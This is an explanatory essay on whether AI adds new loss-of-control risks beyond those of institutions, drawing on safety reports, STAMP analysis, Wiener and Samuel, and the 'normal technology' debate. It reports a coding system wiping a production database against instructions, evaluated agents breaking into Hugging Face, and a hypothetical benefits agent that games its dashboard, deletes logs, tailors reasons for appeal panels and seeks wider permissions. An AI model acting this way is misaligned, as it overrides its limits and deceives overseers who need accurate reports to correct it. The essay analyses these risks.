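# Does AI only speed up what institutions already do, or does it create new risks of losing control?

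## What would count as losing control, and as a new kind of risk?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, or the institution that runs on it. An institution is a lasting organisation, such as a company, ministry, army or court, that acts through rules and roles. People had trouble controlling institutions long before computers, so researchers disagree about how much AI adds. On the continuity view, AI risks are of the same kind as those of earlier tools and institutions, though perhaps larger or faster. On the discontinuity view, AI systems that plan and act for themselves bring risks that earlier tools and institutions did not. On a third view, a new kind of risk arises when institutions stop needing people, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed.

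### One office, run three ways

In a hypothetical public office, twelve clerks together decide 300 housing support claims a day. They read the forms, phone applicants when something looks odd, and apply a rulebook that the legislature approved. The legislature cannot read every claim, so it delegates, which means it gives others the power to decide on its behalf. This makes the legislature the principal, the person or body for whom a delegate acts. In practice, delegation runs in a chain from legislature to ministry to office manager to clerk, and each is the principal of the next.

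Later the office buys a fixed program. Programmers translate the rulebook into code. For example, the program approves payment if income is below one figure and rent is above another. The same form always produces the same answer. If the programmers copied a figure wrongly, the program repeats the mistake in every case it affects, but an engineer can find the line of code and change it.

Then the office replaces the program with an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools without a person directing each step. A chatbot, by contrast, waits for a question or an instruction, as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) explains. The manager connects the agent to the claims database, the tax records, an email account and the payment system, and tells it to clear the backlog while keeping wrongful payments low. The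 agent works out how to do this as it reads letters, asks landlords for leases, drafts decisions, and releases or stops payments.

Suppose the agent finds that applicants who receive a request for one more document often give up, so that sending more requests closes files and shrinks the backlog. Nobody at the office wants this, so it is a case of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. Whether anyone catches it depends on oversight, the ability of people to see what a system does, judge it, and change or stop it in time. Clerks with a quota to meet could discover the same tactic, as a defender of the continuity view will point out.

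### How much has to go wrong

Whether the manager of that office has lost control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which experts from some thirty countries advised on, defines it more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

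*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions, each negotiated at length by experts, to a real event in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, because nobody could reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple.

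Newer definitions still differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report, as summarized by ASIS, an association of security professionals, covers cases where regaining control is expensive as well as cases where it is impossible. That sounds like a slightly lower bar. In September 2026, a panel of forty experts set up by the UN General Assembly lowered it further. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's definition requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" and does not mention whether they can regain control.

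A broad definition of loss of control would include every disobedient program, and Stix and colleagues worry that officials would stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. Under a narrow definition, nothing would qualify until it was too late to act. They therefore divide the term into three grades. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example.

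An event's place on this scale depends on its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system and by halting whatever it has already set in motion. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail to estimate economic damage. They set the upper limit of Deviation at about $1.4 billion, adapted from the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event.

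The scale is logarithmic. A loss of *D* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so one dollar scores 0 and $550 trillion, the paper's figure for extinction, scores 100. Deviation, the lowest grade, ends at $1.4 billion, which scores 62, so it takes up most of the scale but covers less than a three-hundred-thousandth of the dollar range. If a national version of the benefits office wrongly withheld $1,000 a month from 50,000 households, the loss would take 28 months to leave the lowest grade, though the families would probably not consider the harm minor.

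The grades are useful as vocabulary, but little data supports them. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so readers cannot use their graph to tell a brief disaster from a mild problem that nobody can shut off. All twelve scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none of the plotted cases falls in the Deviation grade. They also set aside human disempowerment, the outcome that most concerns people who hold the third view, because they considered it too uncertain to estimate.

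### Losing it and letting it go

Loss of control can be active or passive, a distinction that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) traces to the 2025 Safety Report. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. For example, the loss is active if the benefits agent deletes the log that would show its extra document requests, and passive if the log is still available but the supervisor has given up reading it.

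The newest edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists loss of control among "risks from malfunctions" and puts people's over-reliance on automated output separately, under systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the loss-of-control scenarios as ones that could arise if systems learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. This is the active form of losing control. The classification matters because a malfunction is a fault in a machine, and an office whose supervisor no longer reads the log may have no faulty machine.

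Safety engineers can describe such an office using STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method that Barrett and colleagues borrow from the engineer Nancy Leveson. In STAMP, control belongs to a whole arrangement of people and machines. A controller sends commands to a process through an actuator, and a sensor reports back. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", which is its picture of the process's current state. The arrangement is safe while it stays within stated limits. When it moves outside them, control has failed somewhere in the loop.

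In the benefits office, the supervisor is the controller, the agent's handling of claims is the process, the settings and instructions are the actuator, and the sensor is a dashboard that counts closed files. One limit is that no eligible household should go without support. When the agent sends its surplus requests, files close and the dashboard shows good numbers. The supervisor, who relies on the dashboard to understand the process, leaves the settings alone. Every part is working as its makers intended, but eligible households are going without support. Barrett and colleagues make it a central point that a system can still become dangerous when each AI in it operates exactly as its makers trained it.

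An engineer using the companion technique, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), would start with the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. The engineer would then draw the control loop, list the commands that would be unsafe, and ask what could cause each one. In this office, the engineer would soon find that the dashboard gives poor feedback. The office needs a better source, such as a weekly phone call to thirty people whose files the agent closed.

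Barrett and colleagues' framework fits the continuity view, since the loop could just as well contain clerks or a chemical plant. They acknowledge that it covers only a simple loop and does not address alignment, and they leave arrangements with several AI agents, or with no single controller, for later work. Stix and colleagues looked at what "loss of control" means in other industries and found a car yawing off its driver's path, an aircraft leaving its flight path, and nuclear fuel going missing. They note that none of those industries has had to account for an agent that itself drives the loss.

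### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The debate is older than any of these definitions. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950, revised in 1954) used the term "machines of flesh and blood" for bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. He judged a proposed machine for helping to govern a state far too crude to take power by itself, but he feared that some people would use it to increase their control over everyone else. This is nearly the continuity view, although a few pages later he warned that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make the decisions people would have made.

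In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored positions by assigning numerical weights to features such as pieces and mobility. Between games, it reviewed the record of past play and changed the weights to those associated with winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

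Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. But a machine can act faster than they can understand it, so their criticism may come long after it matters. He added that people who have the power to intervene must also know when to use it. He compared the operator to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they cannot sense where their legs are. He also described a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

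Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program of the day, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, according to extracts in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

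Samuel had a good point about responsibility. If a machine's aims are always somebody's aims, somebody is always responsible for them, and describing machines as wilful lets that person avoid blame. He held this view for decades. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings", though he conceded that the progress of computers since then would have worried Wiener even more.

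This reply probably relies too much on the phrase "subsidiary intentions." The benefits agent's surplus requests do derive from the manager's instruction to clear the backlog, so on Samuel's account they are the manager's subsidiary intention, even though the manager never knowingly intended them. Wiener's warning depends only on the possibility that an order will have consequences its giver didn't intend, as when the bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will. However, Wiener did invite the reply by comparing clever machines to clever slaves and remarking that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. That comparison suggests a machine with goals of its own, and a checkers program was poor evidence for one.

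The two sides disagreed again in autumn 2026, about an incident in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the UN panel's view, people lost control because three things came together: the agents were pursuing a goal their developer did not want, they were able to pursue it, and nothing in their surroundings stopped them. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the panel had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and set aside ordinary corporate liability. The two accounts differ less than that title suggests, because the panel had itself named neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson, according to the United Nations. The panel then added the graver concern that current training can lead agents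 to adopt goals of their own, and Samuel and Wiener would still disagree about that.

### When more becomes different

A difference of degree is often still cause for concern. If the office described earlier decides 300 claims a day, gets three in a hundred wrong, and every wrong decision leads to an appeal, it receives nine appeals a day. A panel that can hear ten a day keeps up indefinitely. If the number of claims doubles and the error rate stays the same, 18 appeals arrive each day while the panel still hears ten, and after a working year of 250 days, 2,000 households are waiting. Only the number of errors has changed, but there are now more than the panel can correct, so the backlog keeps growing.

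Because a second panel would solve this problem, we can treat the risk as different only in degree. A risk is different in kind if no amount of the existing safeguard would address it. If the agent has learned which written reasons satisfy the appeal panel, and gives those reasons whatever the actual basis for its decision, ten more panels reading the same files would be satisfied too. The office would need a new safeguard, such as a way to check the agent's stated reasons against the actual basis for its decision.

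The test is imperfect because a change of degree crosses a threshold when it requires more of a safeguard than anyone can supply. At 300,000 claims a day, the same error rate yields 9,000 appeals, and the country would need 900 panels. It may not have enough judges to staff them. If it doesn't, the old remedy is out of reach, even though the risk arises in the same way as before.

### Five questions to ask of any delegate

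Five comparison questions help show where such thresholds lie. They apply equally to an army, a piece of software and a clerk, so using them does not prejudge whether AI is special.

| Question | Clerks | Fixed program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim does the work pursue? | The law's, mixed with the clerks' wish to get home on time | The law's, as the programmers understood it | The manager's instruction, as training has shaped the agent to pursue it |
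| Can those who carry it out refuse? | Yes: a clerk can object, resign or call a newspaper | No | Perhaps, if the maker trained it to decline such orders |
| Can anyone stop it in time? | Usually, since each decision takes a while | Yes, once someone notices | Only if someone notices before the emails and payments go out |
| Does it resist correction? | Often, through habit and self-protection | No, though old code can be slow to change | In dispute |
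| Can anyone undo the result? | Back pay restores the money, not a lost home | The same, for more households at once | The same, and the agent may also have acted outside the office |

The refusal row changes before the office uses any AI agent. When the office bought its fixed program, which is ordinary software, it lost twelve people who could have refused an unjust order. Anyone who considers that loss the main problem is objecting to automation in general. They also have some reason to take the third view seriously, since it concerns what happens when the people are gone.

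The order of the columns is misleading on aims and correction, because the agent resembles the clerks more than the program. Like the clerks, it has discretion and may interpret an instruction in its own way. Clerks also resist correction, sometimes for years, and the office has long dealt with that through salaries, training, the threat of dismissal, the law, and colleagues who talk. These methods work on people who need the job and have to live in the town.

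## Are companies and states already machines that nobody fully controls?

Wages, laws and the risk that colleagues will talk help control individual clerks, but it is less clear what controls the institution as a whole, since it can do things that none of its members chose. Several writers have concluded that companies and states are already artificial agents, which people built and now only partly control. Wiener anticipated this idea with his phrase "machines of flesh and blood", and people now use it both to dismiss warnings about AI and to support them.

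### How a company can have an aim that nobody chose

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a 2017 talk at a hacker congress, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as very old and very slow AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. The law treats a registered company as a person separate from its owners, and the company can outlive all of them.

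According to Stross, every company has an overt goal, such as making cars or selling life insurance, and an implicit one, to bring in revenue. Nobody has to believe in the implicit goal, because companies that fail to make money go bankrupt or rivals buy them, so most of those still trading are ones that made money. Stross compared this pursuit of revenue to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into them regardless of what that does to people.

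A company usually earns revenue by doing what it claims to do, but its managers can also change the world around it so that the money comes in anyway. Stross's main example was the car. Mass motoring needs fuel stations, roads and oil, and it benefits from jaywalking laws and sprawling suburbs, so car makers paid lobbyists to get favourable laws. About 1.25 million people a year were dying on the roads when he spoke. Car makers did not want these deaths, but none could have ended them by its own decision.

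In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman extends the argument to states. He begins with a seventeenth-century picture of the state as a giant artificial man, and holds that an agent needs only to be able to act in the world. It doesn't have to think, just as a thermostat turns on the heating without knowing why. Runciman argues that modern states and corporations are more like machines than like ancient Rome, because the same design works with very different people in very different places, as it has in Denmark and South Korea. He calls the result the "First Singularity", a transformation in which economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled.

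Samuel complained that describing machines as wilful lets people avoid blame. Runciman has nearly the opposite worry, that seeing a state as nothing but its members lets the state escape blame for its choices. Yet he also writes that if war or overconsumption ends the world, "it won't really be us who did it," which seems open to Samuel's complaint.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi accept much of this picture but doubt that institutions are agents. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi argued that the Singularity, the predicted moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, was over by the end of 1918 and had left behind markets and bureaucracies with a "drive" to expand. He chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), Farrell and Shalizi responded to an internet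 joke that compares language models to shoggoths, the artificial servants in a horror story who rebel against their makers. They argued that markets and bureaucracies are similar to language models but much older.

Markets, bureaucracies and language models all handle more information than any person could. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) gives the example of a battery manufacturer, who needs to know the price of lithium but not how to mine it. A ministry similarly sorts millions of people into a few categories. Prices and categories both discard most of the detail, and people whose circumstances depend on that detail can suffer badly. Farrell insists that none of these systems is intelligent or can choose for itself. But they all have collective tendencies that nobody can trace back to particular people's wishes.

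Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) describes the worst case of this kind. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. In safety engineers' terms, the controller had a false picture of the process. Whether or not the Chinese state counts as an agent, it did something monstrous without any single official needing to intend it.

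### Does a company really maximise anything?

Real companies are less single-minded than the paperclip maximiser. Herbert Simon, who helped found both AI and the modern study of organisations, held that people usually "satisfice", settling for a good enough solution because they cannot work out the best one. *AI as Social Technology* cites two of his cases from American government. The Work Projects Administration, which ran public jobs during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. The War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the war against those of civilians. No formula could determine how much of one aim to give up for the other, so officials at every level kept renegotiating what their goals meant.

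Private companies don't pursue a single goal either. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal prosecution. Stross himself conceded that companies have several agendas, including profit, new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

Arbital also makes the more technical objection that companies do not meet the conditions of coherence theorems. These theorems show that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single quantity. Suppose a company's board must choose between expanding, automating and paying a dividend. Ann ranks them in that order. Ben prefers automating, then the dividend, then expanding. Carla prefers the dividend, then expanding, then automating. By two votes to one,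 the board prefers expanding to automating, automating to the dividend, and the dividend to expanding. Each director is consistent, but the board's preferences go round in a circle, so no single quantity can explain them.

I would not call a company a paperclip maximiser after that, but the argument about institutions can do without one.

Steady pressure in one direction is enough to move an institution away from its stated goals. A company can neglect its environmental pledges for years but cannot miss payroll for long, and everyone who works there knows that the pledges will give way if the two conflict.

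The objection also applies to AI. According to *AI as Social Technology*, optimisers adjust a language model during training, but the finished model is not an optimiser, and its behaviour tends to become less coherent the longer it reasons. If so, companies and current AI systems are more alike than the paperclip story suggests. The Chinese officials were not jointly maximising anything either, so this is only mildly reassuring.

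### Two lessons from the same likeness

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, used the comparison to explain why rich technologists fear AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's scenario of an AI system that is tasked with picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thought this fairly described a technology startup, which hopes to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors, and that Silicon Valley had imagined "a devil in their own image".

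Much of the essay is about insight, by which Chiang means the ability to step back and ask whether one's current course is a good idea. Most adults have this ability, unlike the strawberry picker. Chiang argues that companies do not question their course either, because capitalism does not reward managers for using their insight. In a later interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang made the general point that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

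The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agreed that companies resemble future AI systems, but he denied that this shows superintelligent AI is imaginary. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) groups both with evolution as "non-human optimizers". Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, but that doesn't make fusion power impossible. He was also wary of diagnosing projection, the habit of attributing one's own faults to others. When a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she is the one who hates them, and then learn that the husband has been abusing them. Alexander added that the theory of AI risk came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's tycoons took it up later.

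Some readers replied under Alexander's post that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had used Musk's fears only to illustrate it. This is partly fair, but Chiang did write that the fears, though probably sincere, need not reflect a real threat. The essay offers little direct argument for that beyond the claim that superintelligence is too vague an idea to predict. Chiang's discussion of insight arguably weakens his own position. If a company full of thoughtful people can still behave thoughtlessly, then intelligence does not guarantee restraint, which is what people who worry about AI have been claiming.

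Others conclude, more alarmingly, that humanity has a poor record of controlling even weak optimisers. Stross described two ways regulators fail. The first is capture, which happens because a regulator needs staff who understand the industry, and most of those people come from it. When he spoke, a former Verizon lawyer was running the American telecommunications regulator. The second is lag. The European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors, and a European court decided that Uber was a taxi service about eight years after the company was founded. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* applies the same lesson to the suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI system. A system that powerful would also be extremely valuable, so unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock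 Exchange.

Chiang's essay also supports this lesson. He finds it ironic that a society that did nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good hopes to build friendly AI. But Stross credits government regulation with making cars far safer than they were in the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra, and Runciman credits states and corporations with helping to reduce poverty and disease. A defender of the continuity view could read this history as evidence that people can live fairly well alongside powerful agents they only half control. Whether that applies to AI depends on what made companies tolerable.

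### What holds companies back

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises them, and AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to beginners, applies them to companies.

| Form | What it means | Does a large company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does what a human mind does, but much faster | No: no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute |
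| Collective | Combines many smaller minds to far outperform any existing system in many fields | In part: it can design every component of a phone, but Bostrom meant something much more powerful |
| Quality | Is at least as fast as a human mind and far more intelligent | No: ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity |

Big companies get so much done that it is easy to miss how human speed limits them. In the benefits office, twelve clerks decide 300 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so each claim takes a clerk about 18 minutes. Twelve more clerks would double the number of decisions, but each one would still take as long. *Superintelligence 5* makes the same point with a shoplifter at Target, the American retail chain. The company reacts no faster than the employee at the door, and any cleverness it adds went into its procedures months earlier.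 This slowness gives governments time to respond. Software has no such limit. Bostrom estimates that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons, though that does not mean a computer thinks ten million times faster.

How much a group can outperform its best member depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides into parts. Strategy is harder to divide, and Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world even though his opponents pooled their ideas over the internet. Arbital suggests that if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it would have found its strongest player and played only slightly better than that person.

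Hiring more people helps little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each employee proposes one plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If managers always choose the best plan, its expected score is about 65 with ten employees, 75 with a hundred and 82 with a thousand, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers do not always recognise the best one. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators at first thought one of its most important moves was a mistake, and a committee would probably have rejected it.

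Runciman considers the ease of replicating modern states and corporations their most important feature, but only their design is copied. A coffee chain can open its thousandth shop from a manual, yet it still has to hire people with their own opinions. A copy of an AI agent has the same skills and aims as the original. Bostrom thought such copies might therefore cooperate unusually well. He may have been too confident, since copies with different instructions and files could still work against each other. Using copies still weakens oversight, because one of twelve clerks might object to a bad order, whereas twelve copies of an agent will probably all object or all comply.

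Copying can also help the people in charge. An engineer can duplicate an agent, test the duplicate a thousand times and go back to an earlier version if the results are bad, which no legislature can do with a ministry.

The most important difference between institutions and AI is probably that institutions need people to carry out their work. Shalizi observes in *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023) that language models take in the products of human intelligence, whereas markets, corporations and states operate through human beings. Those people can leak documents, strike or refuse to do the work. According to Arbital, even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. The law can also punish them individually. A chief executive who had a rival murdered would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company. Every company also has to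 deal with governments, competitors and trading partners whose people think as fast as its own.

An institution's human members limit what it will knowingly do to them, but they are a much weaker protection for outsiders, or against harm that nobody inside can see. Employees will rarely help to destroy themselves, but tobacco companies had little trouble finding staff to sell cigarettes. China's famine years also happened under a state made up entirely of people.

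### Which view the comparison supports

The comparison supports the continuity view about how harm begins. The benefits agent that closes files by asking for more documents and the Chinese province that reported imaginary grain both produced good numbers while harming the people behind them. Neither case requires malice or even a coherent goal. People who study organisations have decades of experience with this problem, so it would be foolish to credit computer science with discovering it.

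Most methods of restraining companies work on people who fear prison, want to keep their reputations or refuse orders they find wrong. This supports the view that AI creates new risks, at least where remedies are concerned. Longer prison sentences will not deter software, so by the earlier test the risk is different in kind. They may still deter the software's owners, so the old remedies keep some of their force as long as owners can control what they run, but whether owners can do so is disputed.

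Arbital warns against using the comparison to skip this dispute. Arguing that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than a company assumes that anything with a precedent is harmless, and someone who calls companies the real danger still has to show that AI isn't dangerous too. Both warnings are sound, but Arbital's list of differences needs some care because it compares companies with a hypothetical paperclip maximiser. The maximiser is motivated to kill everyone who opposes it only because the thought experiment stipulates this. The differences in speed and copying don't depend on the thought experiment, since they are properties of ordinary software.

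Farrell and Shalizi would resist the discontinuity view even here. In *AI as Social Technology*, they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and liken them to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. The library comparison suits a model that answers questions about what people have written, but it suits the benefits agent less well because, unlike a library, the agent sends letters and stops payments, and it needs no self or motives of its own to do so.

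These comparisons become harder once companies use AI themselves. Runciman notes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this. A company that replaced its staff with agents could gain speed but lose the people who might have refused orders. Yet in Blake Smith's account of Runciman's book, states and corporations are also the best means people will have of restraining AI. An institution can restrain AI only if someone inside it still understands what the AI is doing and has the authority to stop it.

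## Why do some researchers call AI a normal technology that people can control?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to keep the understanding and authority they need to restrain AI. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 that soon became the best-known modern statement of the continuity view. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word isn't meant to play down AI's importance. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

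These researchers use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it. Their main opponents, members of the AI Futures Project, reject the prediction but accept much of the prescription. *AI 2027*, a scenario written by members of the project, describes AI systems that take over AI research, become superhuman within a few years and begin to escape human control.

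### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into applications, and adoption is the decision to use those applications. Each stage has its own speed limits. Because most benefits and harms come only when people use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to transform society over decades.

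These researchers give little weight to faster laboratory work because the later stages can take much longer than invention. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new method takes two years to invent, three to turn into a dependable product, and fifteen for most of an industry to reorganise around. If AI cut invention to a single day, the whole process would still take eighteen years.

These researchers draw much of their evidence from fields where mistakes hurt people. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Hospitals have reason to be careful, because a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The danger of errors also slows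 down learning. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because they could not safely practise on public roads at that rate.

Even popular products may change work slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides named after the essay, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

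The main published reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that this evidence describes the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, points to a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a decision by their hospitals. The same could happen at the benefits office, where a clerk might paste applicants' letters into a chatbot while the ministry spends three years choosing an agent. Hours of use are also a poor measure of influence, since an official could get the formula for a national tariff from a chatbot in one session.

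Alexander adds that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own systems best, so a hospital's reasons for delay hardly apply to them. He also doubts that machines must learn slowly from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, which suggests that the two decades reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data. Researchers may be able to improve that.

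In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said that they disagreed because they were asking different questions. She said that the slowest adopters determine when AI will have replaced people in every job, while the place where the first explosive harm happens depends on the fastest adopters, including criminals, who do not wait for regulators.

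Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance in a given year of giving an agent dangerous access without proper checks, independently of the others. Among 100 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Among 1,000, it is more than 99.99%, although the average organisation is still very careful. How much damage a careless organisation can do is a separate question, and Narayanan focused on defences in his reply to Cotra. He thought the world's defences were fairly good against cyberattacks and terrible against pandemics, with or without AI.

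### From capability to power

Slow adoption would only delay the problem if AI systems became uncontrollable once they were capable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument addresses this possibility by distinguishing capability, or what a system can do, from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Narayanan explained on a podcast, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), that power depends on both the AI system and the environment in which people deploy it, and that people control the environment.

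Suppose the benefits office gives its agent a new model that is twice as good at reading tax law. The agent is now more capable, but its permissions are the same. If it may draft decisions but only a clerk may release or stop a payment, the new model writes better drafts without gaining power over a household.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable AI system gains power only if people give it power. People have to deploy the system, connect it to other systems and trust it with decisions, and they can refuse at any of these points even if nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Those who fear losing control to superintelligence expect greater capability to bring greater power almost automatically, so they think safety depends on alignment.

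*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The guide considers control without alignment possible and not even particularly hard. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of the debate between the two camps, those who see AI as normal technology do not necessarily rule out superintelligent models, but they reject the idea of a sudden leap to them in the next few years.

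The argument works well for the permissions a manager sets on the first day. It is weaker afterwards because, unlike electricity, a tool that plans can look for ways around its safeguards. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a missing permission as an obstacle and look for another program with wider access, or write a persuasive note to the clerk who has to approve the payment. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed, so greater capability can bring power that nobody meant to grant. A second agent could watch the first, but Cotra doubts that this would be enough if misaligned systems could coordinate.

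This shows that an office cannot write its permissions once and reuse them for every later model, as it could with wiring, though it does not show that a given agent will try to get around them. The office would have to improve its controls as the agent improves, and somebody would have to test them as part of their job.

### More people minding machines

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that, as AI advances, people will spend more of their working time on AI control. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will consist of control and specification, which means telling AI systems what to do. The precedent is the industrial revolution, when machines took over most physical work and people moved to other tasks.

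Jobs can last even when experts predict that AI will eliminate them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession has been projected to grow for decades. He knows of no particular skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

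In the benefits office, a clerk takes 18 minutes to decide a claim. If checking an AI agent's draft takes six minutes, the twelve clerks can check 900 drafts a day, three times as many claims as before. They keep their jobs and the public gets faster decisions. But if the agent drafts 9,000 decisions a day, the clerks can check only one in ten. The ministry must then hire another 108 people, slow the agent down or send out most decisions unchecked.

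The forecast therefore depends on employers paying for control. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, because poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense. That is plausible when the mistakes hurt the employer. But the benefits agent's needless requests for documents hurt applicants while making the office's figures look better.

Cotra also described how competition could leave chief executives in charge only "on paper", because they would have to let AI make every decision if their rivals did. Narayanan replied that the world was "definitely headed" there, but he wasn't sure this was a safety risk. He compared running a company without AI to running one without the internet, which would now be absurd. He expected the change to take decades and thought it was too early to reason about companies run entirely by AI.

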